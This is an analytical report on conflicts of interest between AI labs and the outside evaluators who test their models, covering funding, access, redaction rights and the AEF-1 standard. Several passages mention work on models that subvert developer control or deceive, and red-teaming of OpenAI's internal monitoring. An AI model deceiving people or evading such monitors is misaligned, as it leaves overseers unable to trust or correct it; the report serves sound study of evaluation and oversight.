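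OpenAI hoped that the exchange would become a model for the industry, but the two companies don't appear to have published another. They came close to a deal for further testing in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives some of the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercially released models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

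The talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting. Ehsan suggests two plausible obstacles. One is that a tester collects many of a model's answers and could use them for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The other is legal liability, because a lab would find it harder to defend releasing a model after a rival had warned it in writing about a danger. There is no evidence that either obstacle ended the talks.

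The liability argument also implies that a lab may prefer a tester who reports problems by phone, or a rival that never tests thoroughly. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs certifying each other could keep smaller competitors out without making models much safer. A new company would have to pay for the same tests and would have no leverage over its examiners.

This concern also applies to a proposed industry standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modeled on the organization through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. No single lab would control a rival's results, but the founders would share an interest in tests that all three can pass, so it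 would matter a lot who governs and funds the body.

### Anthropic's test of political even-handedness

A company can also test its rivals' models without their cooperation. In November 2025, Anthropic compared two Claude models with four competitors on how evenly they treat opposing political views. The test measured fairness more than danger, but it raises the same problems because Anthropic designed it, ran it and used one of the tested models to grade the results.

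The result had commercial value. An executive order from President Trump demanded that chatbots from companies doing business with the government be free of political bias, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that guidance for the agencies buying them was due a week after Anthropic published. Fortune (2025) also connected the announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

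Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair request the same kind of help for opposing political sides, such as one case for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. A model scores well if its two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The table gives the scores and the system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins.

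| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None | Lowest setting |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's | On |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's | Off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's | Off |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None | Low |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's | Not stated |

Anthropic did not rank its own model first, which counts against simple favoritism, but it described the gaps unevenly. It called Claude "more even-handed" than GPT-5, which trailed Opus 4.1 by six points, and similar to Gemini, which led Sonnet 4.5 by three. If the pairs are independent, the 95% range is about 4 to 8 points for the first gap and 1.5 to 4.5 for the second, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Both ranges would be wider if models tend to treat pairs on the same topic alike.

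The system prompts also make the comparison with GPT-5 less fair. Anthropic had recently updated its prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 ran without a system prompt. Anthropic said it used system prompts where they were public and acknowledged that they can noticeably affect the results. Gemini came first without one, so a model doesn't need a system prompt to do well, but GPT-5 might have scored higher with one.

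Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers in the main test, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, more often than human graders agreed with one another (85%). This agreement is reassuring about the grading rules, but it can't rule out favoritism, because the 8% of cases where the graders disagreed is larger than the gap between Claude and GPT-5. A small bias in those cases could account for much of the gap.

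Anthropic also reported a correlation of 0.86 between the even-handedness scores that the two graders gave the models. With only six models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.98. Llama's very low score may also account for much of the correlation. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* provides more useful evidence by charting the scores GPT-5 gave each model. The graders differed most on Llama. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers in which one merely said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down. Claude seems to have followed the stated criteria more closely, but Llama's exact score depends on which model graded it.

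Anthropic corrected one result eleven days later, raising the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%. The correction moved Sonnet from below Grok 4 (34%) and Llama 4 (31%) to above both. The error had hurt Anthropic's own model, and rivals have more reason to look for errors in its favor.

The study's strongest protection is that others can check it. Anthropic released the prompts, the grading instructions and details of the method, and *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) licenses the dataset for anyone to reuse with credit. A competitor could rerun the test with its own system prompt and a different grader.

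Rerunning the test would not show whether it measures the right thing. Anthropic trains Claude toward the same ideal of even-handedness that the test measures, and acknowledges that other measures might give quite different results. A month earlier, OpenAI had published its own test of political bias, based on realistic conversations with ChatGPT, and said that GPT-5 showed less bias than any of its earlier models. Both companies may be right by their own definitions. In a later update on election safeguards, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

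### When a rival owns part of the evaluator

Ownership can give a provider influence over a test published under another company's name. One company can also hold stakes in several competing labs. Microsoft, whose leaderboard ranks models by safety, holds about 27% of OpenAI and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in one quarter of 2026, according to Ehsan. Its interest in how any one lab ranks is therefore harder to predict than if it had a stake in only one.

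In 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI. Alexandr Wang kept a seat on Scale's board while leading Meta's AI work, so the person responsible for Meta's models also helped oversee a company that ranks them. The lack of voting rights limits Meta's formal control but not its financial interest or informal influence.

Scale's clients reacted within days. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end work that would have been worth about $200 million that year. OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, though it said the phase-out had begun before the deal. The labs' main concern was that the training data they ordered from Scale could reveal their research plans to Meta, not that Scale would rank their models unfairly. Scale said it remained independent and would not share customers' data with Meta.

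Meta's stake changed Scale's incentives, though there seems to be no public evidence that it changed the order of Scale's rankings. As Google and OpenAI took their business elsewhere, Scale had less reason to please them and depended more on Meta. Many of Scale's test questions are private, so outsiders can't easily check whether the rankings favor Meta. Scale could address this by letting an independent evaluator rerun a sample of its tests.

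### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A provider can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It measures capability, not safety, but it is a useful precedent because the funding, the secrecy and the corrective steps all became public.

OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark, and Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this. Epoch first acknowledged the support in a revised version of its paper on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when earlier models had solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In January 2025, it emerged that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

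Epoch's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors, and promised them clearer information about funding and data access in future projects. Epoch then published the terms, under which OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them.

If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its maker has seen than on the withheld set, training on those solutions is a possible cause. But the withheld set has only 50 problems, so it can reveal only a large advantage. A model that solves a quarter of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 39%.

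In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, on a different selection of problems, so the lower score is not evidence of cheating. The gap shows why readers needed to know who had paid for the benchmark and who had seen the answers. Had they known, they could have treated OpenAI's 25% as the sponsor's own result until Epoch ran its test.

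### Goodfire, an assessor with two rival labs behind it

Goodfire, a start-up that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer, has had ties to both sides of the rivalry. Anthropic invested in it as part of a $50 million funding round that Goodfire announced on April 17, 2025.

OpenAI became interested in Goodfire after its own models caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks covered "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI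 researcher who works at Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as outside assessors that would work inside the company, under terms that include rules on disclosing conflicts. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs and check the models' alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

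Anthropic's investment and OpenAI's appointment of Goodfire are well documented. The claim that there were acquisition talks comes from The Information, and the claim that Goodfire refused comes from a secondhand account of The Information's reporting. It seems to be unknown whether Anthropic still holds its stake and how large the stake is. The Information calls Goodfire "Anthropic-backed", but that could refer to the original investment. Goodfire raised more money in February 2026, which would normally have reduced Anthropic's percentage unless Anthropic invested again.

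The two ties create opposite incentives. If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from damaging findings about OpenAI. A small investor usually has little say over a company's research, but it may receive information that other outsiders don't. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, has a rule on control by competitors, but a small stake might not count as control.

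The possibility of a sale gives Goodfire an incentive to please OpenAI, and this incentive is probably the stronger of the two. If OpenAI would pay $1 billion more than Goodfire is otherwise worth, a harsh report that lowered the chance of a sale by five percentage points would cost Goodfire's owners $50 million on average. The incentive mostly disappears if Goodfire has firmly decided to stay independent, but outsiders can't verify such a decision. Goodfire could reduce the doubt by publishing Anthropic's current stake and promising not to sell itself to OpenAI for a fixed period after the assessment ends.

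## Partners paid to evaluate from inside the lab

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can examine unreleased models, training runs and internal monitoring, which tests of the finished product don't cover. But they depend on the lab for far more than an outsider who pays to use a public model does.

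### Money, access and publication

A provider can influence an embedded evaluator in three ways. It can pay the evaluator or buy other services from it. It decides what the evaluator may see, whom it may talk to and whether it may return. It can delay or cut what the evaluator publishes.

A lab can influence an outside evaluation through funding, control over publication and access to its models, and giving up one of these leaves it the other two. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, has never accepted funding from an AI company. But it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. An evaluator with a guaranteed right to publish might still soften a report to win the next contract. An evaluator with independent funding and full publication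 rights could write an honest report that misleads readers if the lab showed it only the best-behaved models.

A lab that controls access can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose it starts with equal numbers of strict and lenient evaluators, and after each round keeps all the lenient ones but only about half of the strict ones. After three rounds, about eight in nine of the remaining evaluators will be lenient, although none has changed its standards or taken a fee.

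### Accenture's work for Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. For comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

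Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. When it announced this, Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source exists yet. A pooled fund would remove only part of the conflict of interest, because Accenture would still have other business with Anthropic.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is large. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, which Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment ever. The companies also planned to sell a joint product to heads of corporate IT, invest together in a center for designing new offerings, and develop services for banks, hospitals and governments.

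Accenture earns money when its clients trust Claude. Its clients in regulated industries are the most likely to cancel a project over a bad safety report. A severe finding by Accenture's evaluators could therefore hurt its consulting business, even if Anthropic took the criticism well and renewed the evaluation contract.

Accenture's size and other partnerships weaken this incentive somewhat. A week before the Anthropic partnership, Accenture announced a deal to train its IT workers on OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and build it into their work, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). A firm that can sell either company's models depends less on each of them. But Anthropic is then showing its unreleased models to a partner of its main rival, which gives it a good reason to restrict what Accenture sees.

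Some of the evaluators may come from Faculty, a British AI company that has worked closely with the government. In January 2026, Accenture agreed to buy Faculty and take on its roughly 400 staff, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). A specialist unit would suit this work, and Accenture could separate it from the people who sell Claude. But Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer, a firm-wide role, and the separation will be weak if he also oversees the evaluators.

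In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that an embedded evaluator have no other significant business with the lab, and Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. Stanciuc also objects that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Without such standards, it will be hard to tell whether a reassuring report from Accenture reflects a thorough examination or a narrow assignment.

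### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace. They can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

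Anthropic said that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. This should work well if the evaluators are competent and free to disagree, but readers still have to trust conclusions based partly on evidence they can't see.

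Anthropic also defined independence as holding no equity in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this definition better than Accenture does. The operational part is harder to apply, since anyone who works inside a lab relies on its systems, and Accenture also relies on Claude Code for its own software development. Whether either evaluator meets that part depends on how much reliance counts as dependence.

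Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and has held early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share downloadable AI models, many of which compete with Claude. The company would gain if businesses came to distrust closed models, but it also has reason to stay on good terms with a major lab. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would help with Hugging Face's conflict of interest, because others could check its results.

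### What Anthropic can redact

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, remove evidence from METR's reports. The first major test came on November 5 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI research.

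Under the terms of that assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

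This reason is plausible, but stronger evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is also more useful to a competitor, which strengthens the case for redacting it. Anthropic would therefore tend to redact the most worrying evidence first, even if it applied the rule in good faith.

The missing evidence matters more because, as METR acknowledged, much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR partly made up for this with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

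Redaction doesn't always cause this much trouble. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the cases the report noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. METR had seen their most capable internal models, so deep access doesn't necessarily lead to heavy redaction. The November assessment was probably redacted more heavily mainly because of its subject.

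### Whether METR holds back

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a critical review of a section of an Anthropic risk report. The section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating it completely.

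METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It published two versions of its review and recommended that readers use the first, which covered the report as METR originally received it. The second anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Publishing both is a good way to handle a provider's corrections, because readers of the second version alone might not have learned how serious Anthropic's mistakes had been.

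A second disagreement followed in November, after METR had started working inside Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months after METR's critical review in May, so it evidently didn't punish METR for it. OpenAI also signed a new agreement with METR in November, a month after METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. This is encouraging, but in both Anthropic reviews METR accepted the company's overall conclusion that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen how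 a lab would treat an embedded evaluator that called a valuable model too dangerous to use.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay was published in mid-September, before METR started working inside Anthropic. Amodei had cited government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges considers the comparison misleading because a bank can't send its regulator away.

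Gyges is right about authority, since METR can publish a warning but can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. As evidence that METR is too close to the labs, Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that accountants would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest if they had dated or lived with the people they were auditing.

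A lab can't use friendships as leverage, since it can't grant or withdraw them, and no rule about fees or publication would remove them. But METR's published criticism is evidence that friendships haven't silenced it. Gyges goes further and suggests that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The essay's evidence supports the narrower claim that METR can inform the public but can't restrain Anthropic.

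### OpenAI's four pilot agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas that it wants outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. One principle, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), is that a company should get time to fix the problems an assessor finds before the assessor publishes them. Security researchers often allow such a delay so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a company has misjudged a risk, because publishing it gives an attacker little to exploit.

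The agreements that OpenAI announced on November 16 give its four assessors fairly specific assignments:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. The team will look at training, testing and use within OpenAI, and at whether a model's written reasoning would give it away.
- METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again as well.
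- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and cheating.
- Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested, will monitor and debug training runs.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the nonprofit Transluce in unusual detail. Transluce will take no payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. Apollo and Goodfire could accept a fee, since OpenAI generally offers one to outside assessors.

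OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable for people who will see trade secrets, but it also lets OpenAI reject a known critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell why.

Besides its rules on disclosing conflicts, OpenAI has rules on cooling-off periods for the four assessors. A cooling-off period usually makes people wait before they take a job with an organization they have just evaluated. This addresses a conflict that refusing a fee does not, because a researcher whose employer takes no money from OpenAI may still hope to work there, and six weeks on site is a good opportunity to impress hiring managers.

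### What OpenAI can withhold

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can read it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them.

The second restriction could hide important findings. If Transluce discovered that an internal model deceives its users and that OpenAI's tests miss the deception, the public wouldn't learn the details unless the same problem showed up in a released model. Apollo Research argued in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before release.

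The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. This is better than letting the team under assessment decide. But everyone who can settle a dispute belongs to OpenAI or to the foundation, so Transluce's last resort is to tell readers, as the agreement allows, that the restrictions affected its conclusions.

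Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence, from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The terms also add a rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

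Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off during part of a training run. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If the logs are missing or ambiguous, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. Without that, it can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also makes Apollo depend on the company's cooperation to report failures that leave no good records.

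### Critics of the OpenAI program

Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and the critics mainly complain that OpenAI has not provided it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages.

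If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This could discourage employees with the most worrying information from coming forward, because asking for permission may reveal who they are. Von Arx told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their own blind spots, which documents chosen in advance are unlikely to do.

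Explaining OpenAI's approach, spokesperson Gaby Raila said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

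Starting small is reasonable when a mistake could leak a model or a trade secret. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised two months earlier, when there were no standards either. Anthropic gave METR access much closer to what its own staff had, despite the same lack of standards.

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for choosing four credible partners and valuable subjects when nobody was forcing it to, but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment and looks like a retreat from it. He hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which gives some support to that hope, though they have not settled the details.

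Apollo Research's experience shows how providers can influence evaluators by controlling access. In September, Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee has. In November, it accepted much less. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the pilot's limits publicly as essential to the deal, and its title fairly presents the work as a step towards embedded evaluation. Accepting was probably sensible, because refusing would have left Apollo with even less to examine. Evaluators usually face the same choice when a provider offers partial access, so providers can set the terms without making threats.

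### Is free access a smaller tie than a fee?

METR has done more than most evaluators to avoid financial ties to labs. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its income comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from the UK's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. But METR says that it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. These are a financial benefit, since the companies normally charge for tokens.

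Free tokens probably tie METR to a provider less than a fee would, because a fee can pay salaries or rent, while tokens can only run the provider's models. METR could also afford to replace them. If one investigation used tokens worth $500,000 at list price, that would be less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in 2026. A university group with a budget of $300,000 could not afford to replace the same gift and would have good reason to worry about losing it.

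Access to unreleased models and internal records is a different matter, because no donor can replace it. What an evaluator stands to lose by angering a provider is roughly

F + C + A

where F is the value of future fees and other business, C is the value of free credits, and A is the value of access that money can't buy. Take a consultancy with a $5 million evaluation contract and no other interest in the provider. It has $5 million at stake. A nonprofit that takes no fee but receives $500,000 in credits, and runs an $8 million research program that depends on internal access, has $8.5 million at stake. These figures are invented, but they show that an unpaid evaluator can depend on a provider more than a paid one does.

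Access still seems less corrupting than a fee of the same value. A fee is worth as much to an evaluator that hides its findings as to one that reports them, but access loses most of its value to an evaluator that wants to inform the public if keeping it means staying quiet. A lab would also find it harder to withdraw access discreetly than to let a consulting contract lapse, at least if it had publicized the access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so no single lab can end all its work.

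These arguments are weaker for an organization whose staff, reputation and fundraising have come to depend on working inside the labs. It may persuade itself that softening one report is justified if it secures years of further access. METR refuses fees from labs, which removes the most obvious reason to go easy on them. Its financial independence would be more complete if it also paid for its tokens, but a lab could still end the arrangement.

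The table compares the arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Evaluator and provider | Payer | Access | Publication rights | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Works inside the company on attacks, alignment and safeguards | No common standard for what it must report | Sells Claude services and a joint product; also a partner of OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can say so | Free tokens; social ties between some staff and lab employees |
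| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Samples and records from one large training run | Subject to OpenAI's rules on disclosure periods | Free tokens; the same social ties |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Editorial control, but redactions on request and nothing on internal-only models | Offers Docent, a tool for analyzing AI agents |
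| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing, and its general policy is to offer a fee | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material | Earlier joint research with OpenAI; a pilot with Anthropic; promotes its own product, Watcher |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI's general policy is to offer a fee | Training runs and the internal workings of models | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings | Investment from Anthropic; reported talks on a sale to OpenAI |

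## What evaluators disclose, and whether disclosure works

Outsiders know about METR's free tokens and the limits on Transluce's work at OpenAI because METR and Transluce disclosed them. An evaluator that discloses nothing may have stronger ties to a lab. The main attempt to make these disclosures uniform is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum released on December 4, 2025.

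### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators largely wrote the AEF-1 standard for themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed to AEF-1. Evaluators know from experience how labs treat them, but some of those who wrote the standard must also follow it.

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Three of its requirements deal with conflicts of interest:

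- Requirement 2.2 covers control. The system provider, meaning the company whose AI is being tested, must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Requirement 2.3 covers policy. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations and put it into practice.
- Requirement 2.4 covers disclosure. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. More specific items under this heading cover matters such as shares that a competitor holds in the evaluator and staff who currently work for the provider or a direct competitor.

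Only the rule on control forbids a relationship. An evaluator can have a serious conflict and still comply with 2.4 by disclosing it, so a completed checklist doesn't mean the evaluator has no conflicts.

The clearest adopters are both nonprofits. METR has published checklists with its reports, and Transluce wrote its conflict policy to fit requirement 2.3. No company that hosts models, sells guardrails or trains competing models appears to have published a completed checklist with its safety rankings. This is a predictable weakness of a voluntary standard, since companies have less reason to adopt it the more they have to disclose.

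### Transluce's donors

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on November 3, 2026, discloses funding figures that most evaluators don't. In 2025, OpenAI employees provided 6% of Transluce's revenue and Anthropic employees provided 32%, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. AI developers themselves gave nothing, and Transluce had never carried out a paid evaluation.

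Transluce's policy allows it to accept payment from developers in future, but it would have to disclose the payment and require the developer to disclose it too. No funder can have editorial control or rule out a line of research. Transluce as an organization holds no shares in AI developers. Staff can't evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer, or if they, their spouse or a dependent has a significant financial interest in it.

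The percentages are useful because they show how much money is involved and which way it might bias the evaluator. Transluce, which is about to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, got nearly a third of its 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI's main rival. Its policy covers money from employees of a developer's immediate competitors, so it should repeat this disclosure in the OpenAI report. METR avoids the issue by refusing such donations.

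The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the number of donors and the size of their stakes in AI developers. If forty Anthropic employees gave the 32% between them, Transluce could risk annoying any one of them, but if a single person gave it all, losing that donor would mean cutting staff. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave, so the 32% would exclude outside investors and anyone who had left Anthropic a month earlier but still held millions of dollars in its shares.

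### Iterate.ai's competing products

The second example comes from Iterate.ai, a company with a more ordinary commercial conflict. Its employees Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested eleven AI systems in *IB²* on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and databases. The test measures capability, not safety, but the conflict is the same as in a safety ranking. The paper discloses that its authors sell competing systems, that they ranked none of their own, and that no vendor gave them credits.

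That disclosure is good for its length. Readers learn why the authors might want the tested systems to do badly, and can rule out that the authors ranked their own product first or accepted a gift from a vendor. But poor scores for everyone else could still help Iterate.ai's sales. The tasks are also private, so outsiders can't check whether they suit Iterate.ai's products.

The technical details in Stenstrom and colleagues' paper may be more useful to a suspicious reader than its conflict statement. The researchers ran the same model weights through two hosting companies and got scores of 26.12 and 62.25. One host, DeepInfra, accepted no more than four images per request when the test needed thirteen. The other, CoreWeave, cut off long answers. A competitor could make a model look much worse by picking an unsuitable host, and a statement about payments would not reveal it. The researchers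 could expose the problem because they recorded which host produced each score.

The paper doesn't name the host behind its Qwen3.6-27B result because the host's terms prohibit benchmarking, and it acknowledges that a third party can't reproduce the result. So a supplier's contract can limit what an evaluator discloses, even when the evaluator is willing to disclose more.

### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

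After Joe Bak-Coleman's first essay on who funds the Forum's members, people involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) replied on December 3 that the standard is full of loopholes. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to assess that company, and gets a job offer from it during the assessment. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

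The strongest objection is about employment. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who resigned from one of those companies last week, or who has a job offer from the provider, can truthfully answer no. The general wording of requirement 2.4 would cover both cases, since each is clearly a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, but people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it.

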